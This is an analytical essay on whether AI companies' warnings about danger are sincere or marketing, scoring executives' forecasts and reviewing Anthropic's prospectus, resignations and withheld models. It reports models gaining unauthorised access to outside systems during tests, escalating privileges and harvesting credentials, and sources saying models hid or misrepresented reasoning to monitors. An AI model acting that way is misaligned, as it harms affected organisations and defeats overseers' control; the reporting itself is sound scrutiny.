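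A milder charge is that the companies want credit for their warnings but not the rules those warnings imply. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the accusation that Anthropic opposed mandatory safety plans, independent agencies and protections for whistleblowers while claiming to support oversight. A forum post is weak evidence, but anyone can check this kind of accusation by comparing a company's speeches with its lobbying.

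### "If they believed it, they would stop"

Zuckerberg, among others, wonders why people who fear AI are rushing to build it. Kayser-Bril notes that several executives, including Musk, called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023 and that none of them kept to it.

A lab can sincerely fear AI and still build it, usually on the grounds that rivals would carry on without it. Suppose a lab believes the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent if it leaves the race to others, and 18 percent if it stays in and spends heavily on safety. On those numbers it should stay, even though an 18 percent chance is horrifying.

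But every lab can give this answer, and they can't all be more careful than the others. Staying in the race also speeds it up, so the 18 percent may be too low. And the lab is estimating its own good influence while it has a great deal of money at stake in the result. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), a parody of an AI company's share offering, mentions China and describes the collapse of civilisation as "an acceptable cost of pursuing its noble mission".

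Whether a company supports limits on the whole industry is a fairer test of its sincerity than whether it stops alone. Fear of rivals is no reason to oppose a limit that also binds them, so a company that believes its own warnings should want one. Amodei and Pachocki have both called for industry-wide limits, which is some evidence that they are sincere. The evidence would be stronger if their companies used money and political influence to get such limits passed.

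### What the word "hype" misses

Some of the industry's opponents think arguing about hype is a waste of effort. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer define AI hype as a promise that a tool can do something, or soon will, when it can't or won't. Pointing out a false promise corrects a technical error, but they think the important questions are political and that even AI that works badly can do a lot of harm.

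Their clearest example is "Catch and Revoke", a US State Department programme that uses AI to scan social media and cancel the visas of foreigners whose opinions the government dislikes. Such a system will flag the wrong people. But if the aim is to make foreigners afraid to speak, mistakes help because nobody can be sure of being safe, and criticising the software as inaccurate misses its purpose.

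Blix and Glimmer make a similar argument about wages. They agree with Bender and Hanna that claims about AI replacing workers are advertisements, but add that the advertisements are for investors and employers, and that the same claims are a threat to workers. An employer doesn't need a machine that does the job equally well, only one cheap enough to make the threat believable, just as cheap clothes that fall apart have taken over much of the clothing market.

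Blix and Glimmer share some of the assumptions they criticise. They write that language models are inherently unable to tell truth from nonsense, which is hard to reconcile with models that produce proofs a computer can check. Their main argument doesn't depend on this claim, because if a mediocre system can hold down wages and frighten people into silence, a better one can do so more effectively. "It's only marketing" is therefore a poor reason to stop paying attention, even for someone who is sure superintelligence will never come.

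### Anthropic's prospectus

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public. It warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledges that people hold this concern even "within our organization", according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the warning applies to systems built and run without enough safeguards, particularly if people misuse them or let them act with great autonomy.

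Seven weeks earlier, State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) had argued that the filing would make such warnings risky for the company. Until then, they had done Anthropic little harm and had helped it stand out as the responsible lab. The company's officers and directors sign the prospectus, and investors can sue if it misleads them.

However, that liability discourages companies from understating risks much more than from overstating them. Shareholders sue over risks that a company left out or played down, and it is hard to imagine one suing Anthropic because a catastrophe it warned about didn't happen. Lawyers therefore include every risk they can think of, and they had a particular reason to include this one because Anthropic's staff had been discussing it publicly for weeks. A company whose technology was harmless, but whose researchers feared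 it, would probably put much the same sentence in its prospectus, so the likelihood ratio can't be far above 1.

The length of the warnings proves little either. Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing, or 28 percent, compared with 38 of more than 250 pages in SpaceX's. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts Anthropic's section at 69,800 words, against 15,600 for Meta. But the section for Quantinuum, a quantum computer maker that nobody expects to cause a global catastrophe, was 50,400 words long. Much of Anthropic's section covers ordinary business risks such as cloud contracts, a shortage of computing power and local opposition to data centres.

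Reports of things that have already happened are better evidence. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One model found a password, used it to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and accessed someone's personal information. Inventing this would be fraud, and disclosing it invites lawsuits from the organisations affected. Anthropic also said it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to evade oversight. If so, the incidents are not evidence of rebellion, but they do show that the models are good at breaking into computers and that Anthropic failed to contain them.

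Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that Anthropic's prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety. In his reading, it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats alignment as mostly a routine problem. He thinks Anthropic wants to have a great mission and still sound like a normal company. If warnings of danger helped sell shares, a prospectus would be the obvious place to emphasise them.

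Journalists who called these the wildest risk factors ever filed were comparing Anthropic with other companies, while Mowshowitz was comparing the filing with what Anthropic's own people say. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. In September Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and that he thought this more than 10 percent likely within the decade. State of AI had predicted that the lawyers would recast such talk as reputational harm and regulatory exposure, and they largely did, though the word "existential" remained.

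This is a problem for the simplest version of the marketing argument, but a more careful version still works. Ortutay suggests that the combination of enormous risk and enormous potential is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point, since the company courts business customers as the safety-minded developer. That image benefits from talk of modest danger, but not from a plain statement that the product may kill its customers.

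Anthropic's business plan may be more revealing than the warnings. Mowshowitz says that the plan in its filing to investors centres on "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. He also reads the filing as saying that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it whatever others do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, thinks that current models pose little risk and that the danger lies in future systems capable of recursive self-improvement, which the plan depends on building.

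### What employees say

Hubinger was replying to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and left the AI industry. Coxon had spent three years working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote on X that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Fortune reported that more than 100 million people saw his posts overnight.

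Coxon insisted that this was not a "marketing stunt", but the denial is weak evidence because someone staging one would also deny it. State of AI offers a stronger defence, pointing out that companies spend money to suppress headlines like these, especially before a share offering. Hubinger's reply was even worse publicity. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he said Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. It is hard to see what a company about to list its shares would gain from that reply.

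Resigning is evidence of sincerity, though perhaps weaker evidence than it seems, because people who leave a company usually keep the shares they have already earned, and a famous critic of AI will get plenty of invitations. Coxon was probably sincere, but a single resignation is weak evidence that he was right, because AI labs employ many people and some of them will be too pessimistic. If each of 1,000 researchers had a 0.5 percent chance per year of quitting publicly over a danger that didn't exist, the chance of at least one such resignation in a year would be more than 99 percent. The odds are higher at a lab like Anthropic, which deliberately hires people who take extinction seriously. Its head of safeguards research, Mrinank Sharma, had already resigned in February, writing in a letter that "the world is in peril".

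According to State of AI, Coxon's most testable claim is his statement to *The Wall Street Journal* that in the most aggressive scenarios, things could be out of control by the end of 2027. The claim has a date, but because of the "could", things still being under control at the start of 2028 would not refute it.

A resignation like Coxon's reflects one person's view. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November, relies on accounts from more than two dozen people. They said many employees at the two companies no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that these models had been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

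All of the sources are anonymous. They had good reason to be, since they were criticising their employers and some feared that executives would choose profit over safety. But readers can't tell how many of them had worked with the models and how many had only heard about them. Two dozen people are also a small fraction of the companies' staff and not a random sample, so "many employees" could mean a tenth or a half. Colleagues who talk every day tend to share the same fears, so their accounts are not independent. Some may also have wanted to win an internal argument about whether to release the models.

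Some of the report can be compared with statements on the record. The sources said advanced models hide their reasoning or write misleading versions of it for human monitors, which fits what Pachocki had published under his own name in September. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. Neither reply, as Mills quotes them, disputes the account, although Anthropic was by then a listed company whose shareholders would have welcomed a denial.

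The report therefore deserves more weight than an executive's forecast. It is decent evidence that people inside both companies are seriously alarmed and that their best unreleased models are well ahead of the public ones. It is weaker evidence that the models can't be controlled, because that claim rests on tests no outsider has seen. Mills also writes that the internal models had not yet surpassed humans in virtually every field.

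The Chinese business outlet Yicai covered the Axios story under the question "warning or marketing?" Liu (2026), in *模型太强而不敢发布*, reported that some of the public saw it as more self-praise, and suggested that the labs could win back trust by opening up their research instead of issuing more warnings. Pachocki had taken a small step in that direction two days before the Axios report, when he published some of OpenAI's internal measurements of how well its models predict text, which rival labs, at least, can compare with their own.

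## How earlier forecasts turned out

An executive with strong incentives to exaggerate may still be a good forecaster. AI company leaders have now made enough predictions with specific dates for outsiders to check some of them. The table rates ten of these predictions as of early December 2026. Quotation marks indicate the forecasters' own words.

| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Deadline | What has happened | Verdict |
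| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Musk, December 2024 | "Increasingly likely" that AI will "superset the intelligence of any single human" | End of 2025 | No AI of 2025 matched the best people in most fields | Missed |
| Altman, January 2025 | "We may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" | End of 2025 | Programmers used agents, but OpenAI's typical researcher used them only modestly | Too hedged to score |
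| Amodei, January 2025 | AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" | End of 2027 | AI leads in some fields and still needs human direction in others | Not yet due |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI "writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | AI wrote about half of Anthropic's code that October | Missed |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI "may" be "writing essentially all of the code" | March 2026 | AI wrote over 80 percent of Anthropic's code that May | Too hedged to score |
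| Anthropic, March 2025 | "Powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Early 2027 | AI has proved famous theorems but does not run AI research alone | Not yet due |
| Amodei, May 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs in one to five years | May 2030 | Junior programming jobs have shrunk, for disputed reasons | Not yet due |
| Altman, June 2025 | 2026 "will likely see" AI that can "figure out novel insights" | End of 2026 | AI systems have proved long-open theorems | Came true |
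| Altman, October 2025 | "Plausible" that OpenAI has "an intern-level AI research assistant" | September 2026 | OpenAI announced that it had one | Met, by OpenAI's own measure |
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI may do most or all software engineering in six to twelve months | January 2027 | People still direct and correct AI on long tasks | Due next month |

Only four of the ten forecasts were both firm enough to score and already settled. Two came true and two failed, but four forecasts are too few to measure anyone's skill. Looking at how each forecast went right or wrong is more useful.

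### Ninety percent of the code

Amodei made his best-known forecast at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank. He expected AI to be writing 90 percent of the code within three to six months, but he did not say whose code (CFR transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). If he meant everyone's, he was badly wrong. A study in *Science* found that AI had written about 29 percent of the Python functions from US programmers on GitHub, a code-sharing site (cited in Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*).

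A more charitable reading of Amodei's forecast is that he meant Anthropic's own code. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, read it that way in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (October 2025) and still judged the forecast wrong. He estimated that AI wrote about 50 percent of the lines that Anthropic's staff merged into shared code, though a minority of teams had reached 90 percent. Counting single-use scripts would bring the total closer to 90 percent, but few listeners would have thought Amodei meant those.

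By then Amodei had told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all the company's code, Amodei narrowed the claim to "many teams", but journalists repeated the stronger version. This worried Greenblatt more than the missed forecast did. He concluded that people shouldn't put much trust in Amodei's offhand remarks, even on simple factual questions, unless something more precise and official backs them up.

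Greenblatt, who doubted Amodei's forecast, also estimated how much better his own would have done. "Three to six months" suggests a best guess of about four and a half months and perhaps a 65 percent chance of success within six, which leaves 35 percent for what actually happened. Greenblatt thinks he would have beaten Amodei by a little over one bit, which means giving the true outcome slightly more than twice the probability, or a little over 70 percent. An outsider who initially thought either was equally likely to be the better forecaster should now favour Greenblatt by about two to one, though a couple of results the other way would reverse that.

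The share kept rising after the deadline. In January 2026 a spokesperson told Nolan that it was between 70 and 90 percent across Anthropic, while the head of the company's coding product said "pretty much 100%". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts it at more than 80 percent of merged code in May 2026. The company may therefore still have been below 90 percent fourteen months after Amodei forecast that level within six months.

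However, AI's share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, so it rose sharply in fifteen months. The blogger John Gruber had marked the forecast in his calendar for March 2026, "suspecting it would make for a laugh", but when the day came he wrote in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) that the 90 percent figure might well be true, even for code in general. At Google, AI's share of new code went from 25 percent in 2024 to 50 percent in autumn 2025 and 75 percent in April 2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026).

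Amodei predicted too early a date, but Microsoft's Kevin Scott may have been too cautious. Around April 2025, Scott said he expected AI to write 95 percent of code within five years, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. At Google's pace, the industry could reach that share well before 2030.

### The research intern

Altman was unusually modest when he announced OpenAI's goal of building an AI research intern. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes him calling it "plausible" in a livestream, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* quotes him writing that "we may totally fail at this goal". On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced that the company had succeeded "according to our measurements". It defined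 an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

OpenAI chose the goal, defined the term and judged the result. It also used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded. Among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed someone to step in at least once. A manager might accept that from a human intern, but anyone who took "intern-level" to mean a full day's work without help would say OpenAI had missed its goal. OpenAI published these unfavorable figures itself, which makes the rest of its account easier to believe.

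OpenAI wrote that its research staff use 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every workday of human labour. This figure counts the hours that agents ran, and an agent can run all night without producing anything useful. Kahn mistakenly reported it as three days of research output.

### Forecasts that are not yet due

Anthropic told the White House in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI", which Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", by early 2027. In November 2025 Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, proposed a test of this forecast. He argued that such a system should at least be able to carry out AI research with virtually no human help, so the forecast will have failed if AI obviously can't do that by the start of July 2027. He gave the forecast about a 6 percent chance of coming true.

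He also worked backwards to what should happen along the way if Anthropic was right. By September 2026, AI inside an AI company would usually complete engineering tasks that would take a person many months. OpenAI's record of interventions on tasks of less than a day suggests AI was well short of this in the summer.

But Greenblatt's own expectations were also too low in one respect. He relied heavily on a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, of the longest software tasks a model can do, based on how long they would take a skilled person. The trend suggested that by the end of 2026 a model would succeed half the time on tasks of about 16 hours. Anthropic reports that METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more by the spring. Powerful AI by July 2027 still looks less likely than not, but 6 percent now seems low.

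The forecast about jobs covers a longer period. In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* (2026) cites a Stanford study that found employment in entry-level software jobs down by nearly 20 percent since late 2022. AI has advanced most in programming, so other office jobs have probably been affected less. Nolan cautions that AI is not clearly the cause of the decline even in software jobs. Interest rates rose sharply over the same period, and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic.

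### How outside experts did

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy and colleagues, 2025), a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, questioned 339 computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in the AI industry, along with 60 superforecasters (people who had done very well in earlier forecasting tournaments) and about 1,400 members of the public. Gizmodo reported on the survey in late 2025 in *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*.

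The survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that each description came closest to what had happened. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outdoes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. The average answer for that scenario was 23 percent. Gizmodo wrote that the experts gave the tech leaders' timeline "only a 23% chance", but the survey had not asked how likely the scenario was.

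A forecaster who was certain that 2030 would fall between the moderate and rapid descriptions could still expect 23 percent of the panel to vote for "rapid". The Institute changed the wording of its report after a reader pointed this out. The 23 percent figure shows that experts lean towards slower progress than the executives do, but not how much slower.

In the spring of 2026, the panel answered a clearer question, which defined AGI as a system on sale that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a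 one in four chance of 2039 or earlier. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

These dates are decades later than the executives', so the two groups can't both be right, but it will take years to find out. On questions that events have already settled, the experts have mostly expected progress later than it came. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous math problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. About a year after the survey came out, Alpöge announced a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. A 60 percent chance spread evenly over fifteen years is 4 percent a year, and most of the panel presumably thought the later years more likely.

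The panel also underestimated the pace of progress over a much shorter period. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it forecast the longest software task that any AI would be able to complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours, more than double the record when the survey opened. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

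Forecasters have underestimated AI progress before. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which people forecast how well AI would do on three standard tests. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that experts had assigned probabilities of about 21, 25 and 44 percent to the results that occurred. Superforecasters had assigned lower probabilities, of about 9, 7 and 20 percent. Experts predicted that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, in 2030, and superforecasters predicted 2035. Gizmodo notes that a Google system did it in July 2025.

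Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on world politics, where it is usually right to predict little change. That habit probably hurt them here, and it may also explain why they gave lower odds than experts on recursive self-improvement. METR (2025) reports that, in a survey it conducted with the Institute, experts gave a 20 percent chance, and superforecasters 8 percent, that growth in the effective computing power behind AI would become three times as fast by 2029.

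Outsiders have forecast more accurately when they looked only a year ahead. In a survey about AI progress during 2025, which the research group Epoch AI helped to review, the median forecast was close on most benchmarks and too low on a test of cybersecurity. Greenblatt, who follows AI engineering closely, also forecast more accurately than Amodei over a period of months. An outsider who has detailed knowledge and forecasts only a short way ahead seems to be a better guide than either a chief executive or a large panel asked about 2040.

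*Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really 'coming into view'* (Barfield, 2025) reports that more than three-quarters of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Sean O hEigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher quoted in the article, suggests that companies and academics may disagree because people who are optimistic about today's techniques are more likely to join the companies.

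Murphy and colleagues found little difference between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and industry staff. Of 408 comparisons between these groups, 32 (7.8 percent) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5 percent. The panel may have missed the most optimistic people, because only 20 of its 76 industry respondents worked for one of five leading AI companies. Still, the results suggest that chief executives are unusual even within their own industry.

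### Ability and its effects

The panel's forecasts that proved too slow were mostly about what AI can do. It is less clear that the panel has underestimated AI's effect on the economy, where the executives' forecasts have been less accurate.

AI systems' abilities have risen very fast. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of hard questions from many academic fields. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in early 2025, the best model scored 8 percent. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 percent with tools. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. Mazeika and colleagues found in October 2025 that the best agent did so 2.5 percent of the time. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2.

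The Remote Labor Index is a closer measure of economic value than an exam, because clients had paid people for the same work. But it measures what AI can do when someone hands it a complete project, not whether companies know which projects to hand over or whether anyone needs more of them.

That gap can be large in programming. *AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, 2026) reports findings by Demirer, Musolff and Yang that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match.

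Suppose writing code takes 23 percent of the work of releasing a program, and the rest goes on deciding what to build, testing it and getting approval. If AI made writing code instantaneous but changed nothing else, each release would take 77 percent as much work as before, so a team could release about 1.3 times as much software (1 ÷ 0.77). AI couldn't raise output further without speeding up the other 77 percent of the work.

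Anthropic's own figures follow a similar pattern. Its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, which the company calls "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI, but Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. It adds that some of this work would not have been done without AI. Gruber had also noticed that much AI-written code goes into programs nobody would otherwise have bothered to write.

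Executives seem to have been better at predicting what AI systems would be able to do than what effects they would have, though the evidence is thin. Altman was right about novel insights, but there is little sign in the record of 2025 of agents "joining the workforce". He also said these agents might "materially change the output of companies". OpenAI writes that its median researcher was using coding agents only modestly at the start of 2026, and its researchers were presumably among the people best placed to use them.

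An obvious reason for the difference is that a developer can watch its next model improve months before the public sees it, but can't observe hospitals, law firms or government departments in the same way. One expert on Murphy and colleagues' panel expected thousands of bottlenecks to become visible only after AI had sped up everything around them.

Amodei was more careful about this than people who quote him. In the same answer as the 90 percent forecast, he said that human productivity would rise as long as programmers still had to do small parts of the job. He later argued that a company whose AI writes 90 percent of the code usually needs "just as many software engineers", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*. But he expects AI to take over the remaining parts one by one, in every industry. If he is right, the effects will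 look small for a long time and then grow quickly, so modest figures for 2026 are weak evidence against his forecast for 2030.

Office employment will be the best test. The median expert in Murphy and colleagues' study expected the number of white-collar jobs in the United States to grow by 2 percent by 2030, compared with 6.8 percent if past trends continued. That would be a noticeable slowdown, but far from the collapse Amodei describes.

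### The launch of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Altman said using it felt like talking to a PhD-level expert on any subject. The name led people to expect a leap as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

GPT-5's launch went badly. ChatGPT had a new switch that sent each question to either a faster version of the model or one that reasoned for longer. The switch broke on the first day, which Altman said made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". OpenAI also withdrew GPT-4o, an older model that many users were attached to, and had to bring it back for paying customers within days. Even when everything worked, many people found GPT-5 only somewhat better than what they already had.

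Two White House advisers drew much larger conclusions. David Sacks wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", because the leading companies' models were performing at similar levels and none was improving itself and pulling ahead of the others. Sriram Krishnan wrote that the idea of imminent AGI had been "effectively proven wrong".

Sacks had some evidence for his narrower point, since the companies' models did perform similarly. But a disappointing product is weak evidence that progress has stalled. Suppose launches disappoint 80 percent of the time when progress has stalled and 40 percent when it hasn't, because companies overpromise either way. The likelihood ratio is then 2, so someone who thought there was a 20 percent chance of a stall should raise that to 33 percent after a disappointing launch.

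The name GPT-5 also encouraged a misleading comparison with GPT-4. OpenAI had released several strong models since GPT-4, including two built to reason at length, so users had seen much of the improvement before GPT-5 arrived. Companies decide which model gets the next whole number, and how much it improves on the last numbered model depends partly on what they released in between.

METR's measurements show steadier progress. By Anthropic's account, the best Claude model could complete tasks of about an hour and a half in early 2025 and 12 hours a year later. METR put GPT-5 at a little over two hours, in line with the upward trend. The jump on the Remote Labor Index and the mathematical proofs came the next year. These results don't show that AGI was imminent in August 2025, but anyone who used GPT-5's launch to rule it out was relying on one product when several years of measurements were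 available.

A single success, such as an astonishing proof, is also a poor guide to how fast AI is improving in general, because companies choose which results to announce.

### Why the score is hard to keep

People remember forecasts that came true. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said that he and his colleagues had predicted in 2019 that within five years AI models would be earning billions of dollars and helping people write code. Perhaps they had, but listeners couldn't check what else the group had predicted. If twenty executives each name a different year for some breakthrough, one of them may well be right, and that person's forecast will get more attention than the others.

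Developers also postpone their deadlines. Musk's forecast that AI would surpass any single human by the end of 2025 failed, and Marcus lists it among Musk's other unfulfilled promises. In July 2026 Musk gave a new forecast of five years, but reports differ on whether he meant that AI would surpass any single human or all humans combined. The delay is more than five years if he meant any single human, but only about a year if he meant all humans combined, because in 2024 he had said AI was almost certain to reach that point by 2030.

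Amodei's dates have been less precise than the table suggests. In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House to expect powerful AI by early 2027. That same month, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that it would take two, three or "maybe four years", and that he was 70 or 80 percent confident. If powerful AI arrives in 2028, it will be within his range but later than Anthropic's date. In January 2026 he wrote that it could be one to two years away but "could also be considerably further out", which is consistent with almost any arrival date.

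In 2025 he said AI "could" wipe out half of entry-level office jobs in one to five years. In January 2026 Axios quoted him as saying it "will disrupt" half of them, again in one to five years. "Will" is stronger than "could", but "disrupt" is much weaker than "wipe out", because a job can change a great deal without disappearing. Restarting the five years also moved the deadline from May 2030 to January 2031. A fair scorer should judge him on the earlier forecast and record the later one as a new forecast.

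Companies can also make some of their forecasts come true. TechSpot reports that Meta's targets called for 65 percent of engineers in some teams to write more than three-quarters of their code with AI in the first half of 2026. A company that wants AI to write 90 percent of its code can order its staff to use it, whether or not that saves time. Similarly, Greenblatt says that Anthropic's engineers have reasons to use Claude heavily even where it helps little, such as learning how to get more out of it. Anthropic says that it doesn't reward people for the number of lines they write.

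A developer's forecasts are better tests of its judgement when they are about things it doesn't control, such as whether customers will choose to download its programs.

Scoring forecasts can do harm if it punishes only people who make specific predictions. Amodei has a visible miss because he gave a number and a date, while an executive who says that AI will "transform everything" never has to admit a mistake. Greenblatt worried that his own criticism would teach chief executives to be vague, so he made a point of praising Amodei for predicting anything. He also asked Anthropic for more forecasts covering the next three to twelve months, such as how much AI will speed up its engineers, so that people could judge the company's view of the future before 2027.

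## Claims about models the public cannot use

Outsiders could check many of the earlier forecasts by trying the models once they went on sale. A withheld model is one that its developer has built and described but not released to the public. Claims about what it can do now can be tested now, but only by the developer and the people it gives access to. The employees who spoke to Axios in November were talking about withheld models when they said their companies' strongest internal models were unsafe to release.

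OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019, and Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Outsiders have since learned enough about both models to compare their findings with each company's claims.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. It published a paper, some code and a small version with 124 million parameters, but withheld the full model. Its stated reason, quoted in Howard's *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), was that people might use such models to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". The episode became famous for the phrase "too dangerous to release", but OpenAI also wrote that it was "not sure" withholding the model was "the right decision today".

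Most academics who worked on language software said that GPT-2 was mainly a larger version of a model OpenAI had already published, and that the company had no reason to keep it secret except to create hype.

Jeremy Howard, who had helped develop some of the techniques behind such models, partly defended OpenAI. He thought the academics were judging GPT-2 as research, when its capabilities were what mattered to everyone else. He also pointed out that the hard part of a new technology is often showing that it is possible. Holding the model back gave people at least a couple of months to prepare, much as security researchers warn a software maker about a flaw before publishing it.

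Howard estimated that anyone with about $100,000 could train a copy of OpenAI's model. A foreign government planning to interfere in an election could easily afford that, while many of the small organisations that might build defences could not. He said he didn't know whether OpenAI should release the model.

Outsiders can soon check claims about a model that costs $100,000 to copy. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters. OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages that year, with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. It also let four research organisations study the full model before releasing it to the public.

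Some research supported OpenAI's warning about GPT-2. Researchers at Cornell found that 72 percent of one group of readers judged the model's news articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real articles from *The New York Times*, though a person had picked the better samples. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone.

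When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This was weak evidence that the full model was safe, because until then the public had only had smaller versions. The credibility scores are more informative. Readers gave the full model's text 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the largest version already public, so by this measure OpenAI had withheld only a very small improvement for the previous three months. OpenAI gave the small difference as a reason for releasing the full model.

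OpenAI was right that people could misuse GPT-2, but nobody found the large-scale harm it had worried about. Chip Huyen, an engineer quoted in The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, thought at the time that the staged release achieved little because others could easily replicate the work, but that it might set a useful precedent.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws that attackers could exploit, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It said the model was too dangerous for general release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to eleven named partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They were to find and fix flaws in their own software before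 other companies built similar models.

Anthropic offered more evidence than OpenAI had in 2019. It described specific flaws that programmers had already repaired, so other people could examine them. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, where an automated testing tool had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the flaw. Anthropic also reported that, on a test built from known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos produced 181 working attacks and its previous best model, Opus 4.6, produced two.

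The headline figure of "thousands" of vulnerabilities was much harder to check, because about 99 percent of the flaws still needed repair and Anthropic wouldn't describe those. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* points out that the 244-page technical document contains no count of vulnerabilities, and that "thousands" appears only in the launch posts. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a newsletter article, notes that Anthropic hadn't reported how many of the flaws anyone had confirmed, and compares the launch to GPT-2's. It says Anthropic's caution might be justified but had "elements of a publicity stunt".

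Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, criticized Anthropic for giving no false-positive rate and no comparison with existing automated tools, according to the AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*. She added that withholding the model made it harder for experts to validate the claims.

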